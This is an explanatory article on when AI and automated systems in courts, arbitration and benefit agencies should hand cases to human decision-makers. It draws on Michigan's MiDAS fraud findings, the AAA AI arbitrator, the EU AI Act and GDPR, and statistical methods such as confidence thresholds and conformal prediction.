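# When AI in the courts should defer to a person: recognising the limits of competence and flagging sensitive cases

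## What it means for software to defer in a legal case

Software defers in a legal case when it passes the case, or one step in it, to a person instead of letting its own output stand. Courts, tribunals, arbitrators and the agencies that rule on benefit claims use software to screen filings and draft rulings, and in a few settings to propose or issue outcomes. Some of the cases that reach such software are beyond what it can handle reliably. Others involve someone too unwell to take part properly. A system built to defer picks out these cases and sends them to a reviewer, meaning the judge, tribunal member, arbitrator or official who takes over. The cases it keeps are its cleared cases. (Engineers also speak of abstention, where a model declines to give an answer. Abstention becomes deferral only when a person then takes the case; until that happens the file just sits there.)

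### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, partly to catch people who drew unemployment benefits while earning wages. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with the weeks for which people had claimed benefits. Many of the wage figures covered a whole quarter, while benefits are calculated weekly, so the agency averaged the wages. According to the claimants' complaint, as a federal court summarised it in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the formula spread a quarter's income over every week in it, even where the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some of them. So a person who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks.

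The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, later described what followed a mismatch in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. It made a default finding of intentional fraud against anyone who missed the deadline or ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. It made these findings by running "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency had written, usually at night. It then issued the notices, waited 30 days for an appeal, and proceeded to demand repayment, intercept tax refunds and garnish wages. The lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty after leaving a questionnaire unanswered. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues,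 2026) reports that at least one person took her own life after a $50,000 penalty.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no programming to establish. A consulting firm working for the state had suggested that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the finding of fraud.

Published estimates of how often MiDAS was wrong range from 85 to 93 percent, but they measure different things. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) cites a February 2016 state audit in which fraud findings held up in only 8 percent of appeals. But people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that the agency then reviewed 22,427 fraud cases and overturned 93 percent. The agency gave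 the fullest count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved, or roughly 34,000.

The number of people is harder to determine because one person could have several cases. When the review was less than half done, the Associated Press (2017) reported that at least 20,000 people had been wrongly accused.

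According to the agency, most of the reversals concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. If so, the software was often right that people had been overpaid but wrong that they had committed fraud, which carried the penalty.

A further 22,589 cases had gone from the computer to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 percent of these. The gap between 85 and 44 percent is not a reliable measure of the value of having a person involved, because nobody assigned the cases at random and staff could make their findings from the same logic trees. Partway through the review, the agency explained the reversals of staff-assisted findings in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of them, the cause was wage averaging, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor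 had since disallowed. In another 15 percent, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. The investigators had not caught the problem with the averaged wages because they were working from the same numbers as the software.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* now bars it from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified, and requires an employee or agent to examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages. Grant Bauserman had protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency took his tax refund, three and a half months before it declared its own finding void. A $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, according to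 the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) put the number of people sharing it at about 3,200.

The claimants did not win everywhere. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors, in an opinion published by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The four plaintiffs still in that case had received notices and a right of appeal before the state took any money, and the judges knew of no clearly established law that made this inadequate. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Notices and appeal rights can apparently protect the people who run an automated process even when it is very inaccurate.

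### Deciding, drafting and sorting

Software can do three different jobs in a legal case, and deferral means something different in each.

Software defers when it withholds its output so that a reviewer decides the case from scratch. When software decides, its output takes effect unless someone intervenes, as MiDAS's findings did.

Software that drafts rulings still needs to defer even when a person signs every one, because a draft that proposes an outcome already influences the person reading it, and people accept machine suggestions more readily than they should. Here deferral means leaving the outcome blank, or stopping at the doubtful step and explaining why. The consultants' plan for Michigan would have put MiDAS in this drafting role, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software.

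Sorting software only assigns filings to queues, marking them as urgent, routine, suspicious or incomplete. It defers by sending doubtful filings to a person to sort, or to the queue that people read closely. A bad sort can settle a case if nobody closely checks the filings marked routine, even though sorting looks harmless. Sorting was also the first thing MiDAS did to every file.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) divides legal uses of AI into information processing, work that needs creativity or judgment, and prediction. It focuses on how easily anyone can check the result. When software sorts requests by area of law, lawyers can label the same requests and a developer can then count the software's mistakes. A developer can't count mistakes in a legal filing this way, because a filing has no single correct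 version. A deferral rule like "hand over whatever the software gets wrong too often" therefore depends on someone being able to say what counts as wrong.

### Four reasons to hand a case over

One example in Afane and colleagues' paper concerns a worker in Colorado whose employer permanently cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25 for budget reasons. The worker quit within a week. The going rate locally was $32 to $38. The question is whether the worker is eligible for unemployment benefits.

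The state's guidance requires that the pay cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it. The file does not record whether the worker objected, or whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this person's. The reason to defer here is **missing facts**, which somebody has to ask for. Missing law works the same way, when the controlling rule or precedent is not in the material the software has. If it turns out that the worker objected and the cut applied to the whole department, the file is complete, but whether the cut was "unreasonable" is still a judgment on which two experienced officials might disagree. The reason to defer is then an **uncertain outcome**. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both feel like doubt. Afane and colleagues separate them by asking first whether there is enough information to answer at all, and then how sure to be of the answer.

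In another version of the case, the worker was paid partly in shares of a company that has since collapsed, and the software has never processed a case like it. It may still give a confident answer, because nothing forces its confidence to drop when a case is **unfamiliar**.

The final example is the original pay cut again, with every fact on file and the law clear, but now the worker has severe depression and has stopped opening letters. The software should defer even though it may be right about the law, because the worker is a **vulnerable person**, meaning someone with a condition or circumstance, here mainly one of mental health, that makes it harder for them to take part in the case or bears on its outcome.

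One reason to defer even when the software's answer is right is that it is right only about the file, and the parties write much of the file. If someone is too ill to send in a defence, the file shows only that they did not respond, and a default rule gives the other side a clear win. In Michigan the software treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. Kristen Mendyk, another of the plaintiffs, said the questionnaires had gone to an address where she no longer lived. She accepted that she had misreported her wages, but said it was by mistake. The rule could not have distinguished someone who failed to respond because of an old address, as she did, from someone who was too ill.

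The other reason to defer applies even when the outcome would never change. Once a court knows who should win, it usually still has to decide other matters, such as whether to allow more time, whether the person needs a representative, and how to schedule payments. Knowing that the claim succeeds does not settle any of these matters, so better accuracy does very little to help with them, although it does reduce the problem of uncertain outcomes.

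### An invented debt court, and the numbers it needs

An example makes the statistics of deferral easier to follow. Suppose an online court receives 10,000 debt claims a year from lenders, landlords and phone companies. The court and all its figures are invented.

The court's software predicts whether a judge would grant each claim. It learned from **training data**, here 50,000 old claims and the judges' decisions on them. For every new claim, it gives a prediction and a **confidence score**, such as "grant, 93%". The prediction stands if the score is at or above the court's **threshold** of 90%; otherwise, the claim goes to a judge.

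If 7,000 of the 10,000 claims reach the threshold, **coverage**, the share of all cases that the software clears, is 70%. If judges later reread all 7,000 and disagree with 210, the error rate among cleared cases, or **selective risk**, is 3%. The software would have got 900 claims wrong if it had decided all 10,000, so 690 of those claims go to a judge instead. A stricter threshold of 97% might clear only 4,000 claims with 40 errors, a selective risk of 1%, but leave judges with twice as much work. The court, not the software, has to decide how much extra work for judges is justified by fewer errors.

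All this is easier if the software's scores have good **calibration**, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of 400 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 320 should be right. If only 240 are, the software is overconfident, and a 90% threshold will let through far more errors than the court would expect. The court can often correct for this by moving the threshold, but only if the claims the software is more likely to get wrong still receive lower scores.

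The court also runs a detector for vulnerable defendants. Say there are 500 among the 10,000 claims. The detector **flags** 1,350 files, meaning that it marks them for a person to look at.

| | Vulnerable defendant (500) | No vulnerability (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 (**false alarms**) |
| Not flagged | 100 (**missed cases**) | 8,550 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of vulnerable defendants that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of other defendants that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct, here only 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. Precision is much lower than the other two because only one defendant in twenty is vulnerable, so even a 10% error rate among the rest produces 950 false flags, compared with 400 correct ones.

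Researchers often summarise a detector's performance in one figure, the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable defendant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who is not vulnerable. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. This court's detector might have an AUROC of about 0.93. But the AUROC doesn't account for the court's threshold for flagging or how rare vulnerability is, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still be wrong in seven flags out of ten.

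### One claim, from filing to order

A lender files a claim for $2,400 on a credit card. The defendant has 21 days to reply and sends nothing. The claim then goes through a series of checks, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a judge.

1. **Scope.** Has a law or court rule already reserved this kind of claim for a person? If so, the software never touches the outcome.
2. **Completeness.** Does the file hold the contract, the account history and proof that the papers reached the defendant? If the history stops four months before filing, the software asks the lender for the rest, or defers and names what is missing.
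3. **Familiarity.** Does the claim resemble those in the training data?
4. **Vulnerability.** Does anything in the file suggest that the defendant cannot take part?
5. **Confidence.** Is the predicted outcome at or above 90%?

A claim that passes all five checks is cleared, and the order goes out. A deferred claim goes to the judge with the reason attached. Confidence is checked last because a score calculated from an incomplete or unfamiliar file doesn't mean much.

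Each check reduces coverage. If the detector's flags fall evenly across the claims, 945 of the 7,000 that passed on confidence will be flagged, and the court clears the other 6,055. About 70 of those will involve a vulnerable defendant whom the detector missed. The true number is probably higher, because the flags are unlikely to fall evenly. An undefended claim, like the one for $2,400, looks about as certain as a claim can, and it contains almost nothing for the detector to read.

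## Cases reserved for people in advance by law and by scope limits

The simplest way to make software defer is to decide before it runs which kinds of case it may not handle. This was the first check in the invented debt court. A rule like "no family cases" needs no confidence score, and it holds however overconfident the software is. Outsiders can also check whether a court has followed it, which is much harder with a threshold inside a model. Legislators and court authorities write some of these rules, and the organisations that run the software set others for themselves.

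### A construction arbitrator with a narrow remit

In arbitration, the parties have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, generally binds them as a judgment would. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that administers such cases, has offered an "AI arbitrator" since 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the software takes only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. (The ICDR is the AAA's international division.) The software was trained on the AAA's past construction awards, and experts then refined it with labelled examples.

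The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how a case runs. Both sides agree to use the software and submit their claims and evidence. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check that the summary is right. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. The parties never see this draft. A human arbitrator trained for this kind of review reads it, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

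Restricting software trained on construction awards to construction disputes is a crude way to keep it to familiar cases. The restriction excludes disputes over wills, but a building dispute can still be unlike any the software has processed, for instance because the contract uses a new kind of pricing.

The two-party limit excludes cases where someone has to divide the blame among several parties. If a homeowner sues a builder and the builder blames the supplier, the arbitrator has to work out what each of them owes the others. The AAA has left multi-party and cross-border disputes for later phases.

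The documents-only limit mainly excludes cases that depend on whether to believe a witness. If a builder says the owner approved extra work by phone and the owner denies it, somebody probably needs to hear them both. The limit is imperfect, because two people can contradict each other in written statements too.

There is also a ceiling on the value of the claim. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, puts it at either $25,000 or $50,000 in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026). A ceiling limits how much a mistake can cost but doesn't make mistakes less frequent.

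Requiring consent keeps anyone who objects out of AI arbitration. If each side has to agree after the dispute has begun, it also keeps out anyone who doesn't respond, and their case goes to traditional arbitration. In Michigan, by contrast, failing to respond led to a default finding of fraud.

When the parties check the summary, they can catch missing facts and misreadings in time to correct them. Only the human arbitrator can catch legal mistakes in the draft, because the parties never see it. To do so, the arbitrator has to resist the inclination to accept the draft because it looks finished.

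The American Arbitration Association (AAA) chose this narrow scope for "predictability and auditability", according to its February 2026 slides, *Practical Exposure to AI*. It tested the software against completed cases before the launch, and its benchmark is parity with human arbitrators, not perfection. It reports that early tests resolved disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent more cheaply. Those figures don't show how often the human arbitrator had to change the outcome, which would be more useful for judging whether the limits are right.

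In the procedure the AAA describes, the software drafts an award once a dispute is within the limits. The procedure does not depend on the software detecting that a case is too hard for it.

### Rules that forbid handing over the decision

California has since passed Senate Bill 574, which became law on 30 September 2026 and may stop arbitrators there from using such a draft at all. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), the law bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and from relying on AI-generated information outside the record without first telling the parties.

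The AAA opposed the bill. In January, the law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) had concluded that the version then before the Senate would keep the AI arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California. Weighing the evidence and drafting the reasons look very much like parts of a decision, though the AAA can reply that nobody has delegated anything because a person makes every award. A June version of the bill expressly barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence their decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 574* (2026), treated this as another way of stating the basic ban on delegating. That supports the stricter reading, in which the ban covers weighing evidence and drafting reasons, although a court would have to settle it.

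California's judges have more freedom than its arbitrators. The June version of the bill would have made judges disclose any reliance on generative AI in preparing a ruling. The final law instead requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and should consider disclosing its use in anything they provide to the public.

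European data-protection law sets an older and broader limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which Vos quotes, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and authorisation by law. Because of the word "solely", the right does not apply when a person really makes the decision. MiDAS's overnight fraud findings are the kind of decision the article is meant for.

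For consumer disputes settled outside court, 2025 amendments to EU law added a right to know about automated decision-making and to ask for a human review of the outcome. Because the person affected has to ask for the review, this right does little to help people who have stopped opening their letters.

### Rules that require a person to oversee

The European Union's AI Act instead classes software as "high-risk" according to its purpose. The class includes software that helps a court to research and interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to the facts. It also includes software that does the same work for arbitrators and other bodies whose decisions have legal effects for the parties. High-risk software is legal, but its makers and users have to meet extra requirements.

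According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk software stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output, because the review doesn't change what the software is for. The construction arbitrator would therefore be high-risk in Europe even though a person issues every award. Software that doesn't profile people can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Sorting incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases qualifies for this exemption, but recommending whether a claim is admissible does not, even if court staff review the recommendation. Drafting small claims decisions or orders for undisputed debts doesn't qualify either, because the draft is so close to the decision.

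Another entry on the high-risk list covers software that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits. But the Act applies only to AI, and simple rule-following software may not count as AI. For example, the European Commission says a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring would fall outside the Act. MiDAS ran on fixed logic trees, so a European version might also fall outside the AI Act but still be covered by Article 22, which applies to automated processing of any kind.

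The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

From then on, Article 14 of the Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk software while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the software. Courts may give this job to the judge who is using the software to decide the case, a possibility that the article *Judges-in-the-loop*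 examines. *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the final decision must remain a human one.

American state courts have a set of risk tiers to follow, though these are guidance and not law. The National Center for State Courts, which advises those courts, ranks uses of AI by their potential to violate constitutional rights. The R Street Institute, a think tank, summarises the tiers like this:

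| Tier | Examples | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarising meeting notes | Supervise |
| Moderate | Drafting opinions, legal research | Actively check accuracy |
| High | Pretrial risk assessment, sentencing recommendations | Review and make the final decision |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or health | Decide without AI |

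Only the last tier reserves cases for people outright. Drafting a judicial opinion is in the second tier, whereas the European Commission classes the same work as high-risk with no exemption. The American scheme seems to be based on the assumption that a judge can deal with most of the danger by checking a draft for accuracy. That is reasonable for invented citations, but less so for a proposed outcome that the judge might not have reached alone.

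In England and Wales, guidance of 31 October 2025 requires judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it, and to keep private information out of public chatbots. UNESCO launched guidelines for courts in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* reports that the guidelines put human judgment at the centre of judicial decisions and call for "meaningful human oversight".

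None of these rules requires software to recognise a case it can't handle. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires the human overseer to understand the software's limits. Software that drafted every judgment in equally confident wording could satisfy the article if the judge knew where it tended to fail and was free to disregard its drafts. The article allows for built-in safeguards, so a developer could comply by making the software defer to a person, but this is optional. The other rules require a person to make the decision, check the output or be available on request, and leave that person to find the difficult cases without help.

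### Whether a machine may judge at all

Vos thinks it inevitable that AI will decide some cases in some places. In the August 2026 lecture, he says that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them reportedly without human intervention. He expects courts to start with questions that are largely calculation, such as damages for personal injury or the value of shares. He sees no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to have a machine decide their dispute, although the loser might later ask a court not to enforce the award on grounds of public policy.

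Vos takes a different view of people who haven't agreed. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He also considers the right to a human judge so entrenched in English law that, even if he is wrong about Article 6, only legislation could remove it. He gave a reason in an earlier lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026). A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the result.

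Vos's position therefore depends mostly on consent, which his own predictions suggest will be a problem. In the April lecture he expects parties to accept machine decisions almost automatically once they see how much faster and cheaper those decisions are. A tenant who can have a free answer today or a judge's answer next year may choose the machine without any view on whether it judges well. That kind of choice is hard to reconcile with the freely given and fully informed consent Vos wants.

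He also admits that he finds it hard to distinguish a decision made by a machine from one made with its help. He thinks a judge with 1,000 recommended decisions to get through will end up approving them. If so, a court could have a judge sign every order and still impose machine decisions on people who never agreed to them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the more fundamental objection that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if it never made a mistake. The paper's example is a "syntax monster" that has studied the patterns in legal texts so thoroughly that it can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that patterns of words in earlier documents made this ruling the likeliest text. That explains where the ruling came from but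 gives no justification for making Tom pay. A valid legal decision needs reasons that justify it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that any system working from statistical correlations lacks them.

If this is right, no confidence threshold could make a machine's decisions acceptable, and a selective risk of zero wouldn't help.

AI's ability to write out its legal reasons at length doesn't answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument. The syntax monster's rulings would contain a human judge's reasons word for word, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi still rejects them because the rulings weren't based on those reasons. A better reply is that human judges may also reach a conclusion first and find the reasons afterwards. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also doesn't require a judge's reasons to be good, only to be the right sort of thing. By that standard MiDAS arguably did better than the syntax monster, since its logic trees applied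 a rule that somebody had chosen. That rule was terrible, so having the right sort of reason evidently doesn't protect people very much.

The argument is also much stronger against software that decides than against software that drafts. A judge who works from a draft can give Tom a proper answer by testing its reasoning and coming to agree with it, but not by merely signing it.

People who think accurate machines could be fairer point to the failings of human judges. Vos, who shares part of this view, notes that people are biased too and warns against illogically holding AI to a different standard. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions evidence linking harsher sentences to judges who haven't had lunch. Hunger doesn't affect software, and a cheap decision within minutes could help people who can't wait for a hearing or can't afford one. But a flaw in one program can affect every case it handles, as Michigan's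 wage averaging did, while a tired judge affects one day's cases. The argument also depends on the machines being accurate, and Vos says that most countries have not yet built the specialised models they would need, or tested them for reliability and bias.

The two sides disagree about what courts owe people. If courts owe them the correct result, whether a machine may judge depends mostly on error rates, and a good enough deferral rule could settle the question. If courts owe them a decision by someone who can answer for it, a person must decide some cases however accurate the software becomes. Most of the rules above fit the second view better, because they would still require a human if the software improved.

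### Small claims that only look routine

Vos thinks people will quite likely come to accept machines resolving small disputes, at least before any appeal, because of the cost. Category rules give the least protection in these disputes.

A rule that reserves a category of cases for people can only use what is known when a case arrives, such as its type, its value and the number of parties. Even the type can be wrong. A claim over an unpaid loan looks like a contract case, but the parties may be a separated couple arguing over who pays for the children's home. If the sorting software labels it "contract", a rule against automating family cases won't apply to it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that only sorts claims by type can be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it is part of a larger system that influences the decision.

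A claim's value is also a poor guide to whether the defendant is vulnerable. Suppose the invented debt court reserves the largest tenth of its 10,000 claims for judges. If its 500 vulnerable defendants are spread evenly across claims of all sizes, about 50 of them will go to a judge and 450 will stay with the software. The court could lower the limit, but it would have to give judges every claim to reach all 500.

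A consent requirement helps people who don't respond, but not everyone who is struggling. A self-employed builder with severe depression might agree to a documents-only process because a hearing feels impossible, then leave out the evidence that would have won the case.

A rule based on the type of claim, its value or the number of parties would treat the $2,400 credit-card claim from the debt court as routine, because it has a common subject, a low value and two parties. It would do so even if the defendant had paid $20 after a call from a debt collector, shortly before the time limit for suing ran out, and the law was unclear on whether such a payment restarts the time limit. It would also do so if a former partner had opened the account in the defendant's name and the defendant had been in a psychiatric ward for the whole 21 days allowed for a reply.

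## Deferring when the likely outcome is uncertain

The outcome of a claim can be hard to predict even when its file is complete, familiar and within the software's limits. For such claims, the invented debt court relies on its 90% confidence threshold. Whether 90% is sensible depends on how harmful mistakes are and how much time and money reviews take.

### Weighing a mistake against a review

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that recognise characters, and it carries over to courts with hardly any change. Suppose a wrong order costs 10 units, counting money, delay and distress together, and a judge's review costs 1. If a prediction has a probability p of being right, letting it stand costs 10(1 − p) on average. The software should defer when that is more than the cost of a review:

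10(1 − p) > 1, which means p < 0.9

If a prediction made with 95% confidence stands, the expected loss is half a unit, which is less than the loss assigned to asking a judge. At 80% confidence, the expected loss is 2 units.

This assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge errs 5% of the time, a review really costs 1 + (10 × 0.05) = 1.5 units, and the threshold falls to 0.85. In general,

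threshold = 1 − r/w − e

where w is the cost of a wrong decision, r is the cost of a review and e is the reviewer's error rate. The error rate that matters here is the one for deferred claims, which are probably harder than average. A judge who gets 5% of all claims wrong might get 20% of the deferred ones wrong, and the threshold would then be 0.70.

The two possible mistakes may also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose wrongly ordering a defendant to pay counts as 20 units of harm, wrongly refusing a claim counts as only 5 because the lender can easily appeal, and referring a case to a judge who never errs counts as 1. The court should then accept a prediction of "grant" only if its probability is at least 95%, but could accept "refuse" at 80%. A single threshold of 90% would be too lenient on grants and too strict on refusals.

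Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The software only has to place each claim on the correct side of the threshold. That is still difficult for claims close to it, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

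A system can also defer cases where its confidence score is unreliable. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a second model to find such cases and withhold predictions on them. On images and lung-cancer scans, this cut a measure of calibration error by 18 to 25 percent compared with the usual methods, such as deferring when confidence is low.

The bigger practical problem is that courts have no set figures for how bad their mistakes are. A court that can't say whether a wrong order is 10 or 50 times as bad as a review may find it easier to say how many errors it would tolerate among cleared claims.

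### Choosing a threshold from past cases

To do that, the court needs to know the coverage and the selective risk at each threshold it might use. For each of n past claims, let g be 1 if the software would have cleared the claim and 0 if it would have deferred it. Let m be 1 if the prediction was a mistake and 0 if it was right. Then

coverage = (sum of g) / n

selective risk = (sum of g × m) / (sum of g)

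The top line of the second formula counts claims that were both cleared and wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The debt court's figures supply three points on its curve:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9% |
| 90% | 70% | 3% |
| 97% | 40% | 1% |

Researchers often compare systems by the area under this curve, where a smaller area is better. But a court will use only one point on the curve, and the system with the smaller area can be worse at that point.

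A curve drawn from a few hundred past claims also partly reflects chance. If the software clears 300 old claims and gets 3 wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. If it clears 30 and gets none wrong, the true rate could still be over 9%. A court that tries many thresholds and picks the one with the best results is likely to pick one that did well partly by chance.

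Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address this by calculating an upper limit on the error rate for each of a list of thresholds fixed in advance. They then choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping that limit below the target. They make the limits more cautious as the number of thresholds grows. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure marks the target as unattainable. They tested this on general question answering, not law, but it would be very useful for a court to know that its target was unattainable before it bought the software.

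### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses past cases differently. It produces a set of outcomes that remain plausible for the new case, and the software defers when the set doesn't settle the matter. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. With a separate threshold for each outcome and a target of 90%, it would work like this in the debt court:

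1. Set aside some old claims that the software didn't learn from, say 499 that judges granted and 99 that they refused.
2. Run the software on each one and record the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. If it put the chance of granting at 70% and the judge granted the claim, the score is 0.30. If the judge refused it, the score is 0.70.
3. Sort the 499 scores for granted claims from lowest to highest and take the 450th. Suppose it is 0.55. Then take the 90th of the 99 scores for refused claims. Suppose it is 0.80.
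4. For a new claim, keep "grant" in the set if its score would be no more than 0.55, meaning that the software puts the chance of granting at 45% or more. Keep "refuse" if the software puts the chance of granting at 80% or less.
5. Clear the claim if exactly one outcome is left. Otherwise, send it to a judge.

A claim at 93% keeps only "grant", a claim at 30% keeps only "refuse", and a claim at 60% keeps both, so it goes to a judge. For each outcome, the position in step 3 is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of old claims with that outcome and α is the share of misses the court will accept, here 0.10.

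The set can also be empty, which *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) lists as one of the four possible results. With two outcomes, this happens to middling scores when the software is usually very accurate, so an empty set need not mean that the claim is unusual. If the limits in step 3 had been 0.30 and 0.40, a claim at 55% would have failed both tests and should have gone to a judge.

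The method works because a new claim that a judge would grant is equally likely to take any of the 500 places when its score is ranked with the 499 old ones, provided it comes from the same source. It therefore has a 450 in 500 chance, or 90%, of landing in the first 450, and in that case "grant" stays in the set. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the software is, but if its scores were random noise, most of the sets would contain both outcomes and nearly every claim would go to a judge.

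The argument requires the new claims to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, their order would carry no information about which were new. A change in the law or the caseload can break this. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in medicine. Five models for predicting kidney disease had a 90% target. Four met it on patients like those in the calibration data, but all five fell below 30% on a different group of patients.

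Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is easy to misread. It promises that 90% of the sets will contain the true outcome, which is different from promising that 90% of cleared cases will be right. Suppose the court runs 1,000 claims and the true outcome is missing from 100 of the sets. If 800 of the sets contain both outcomes, those 800 can't be misses, so all 100 misses are among the other 200. If each of those has one outcome, half of the cleared claims are wrong and the guarantee has still held perfectly. (Statisticians call the 90% "coverage", which doesn't help, since coverage here means the share of cases cleared.)

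In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) applied conformal sets to risk forecasts for a large probation and parole department. The sets could give a very different picture of uncertainty from the usual tables of right and wrong forecasts. A court that cares about errors in cleared cases has to measure selective risk directly, whatever guarantee the sets carry.

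### Tests on human rights cases

Most of the legal research on this uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The court publishes its judgments with the facts set out in numbered paragraphs, so researchers can give software the facts and compare its prediction with the court's decision.

*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of using a model's confidence to decide when it should defer in legal cases. It combined five language models with four training methods and four measures of confidence. It used about 11,000 cases, the older ones for training and those from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The models were small by today's standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but two findings are still useful. The largest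 model was more accurate than its smaller version but also overconfident on the harder tasks. The simplest measure of confidence, the probability the model gives its top answer, did worse than running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers varied.

Santosh and colleagues also warn that working out the result from the court's own statement of the facts isn't really prediction. The court often finalises that statement only once it knows the result, and the wording may reflect that. A real court would have to run its software on the parties' own papers, which no judge would yet have edited.

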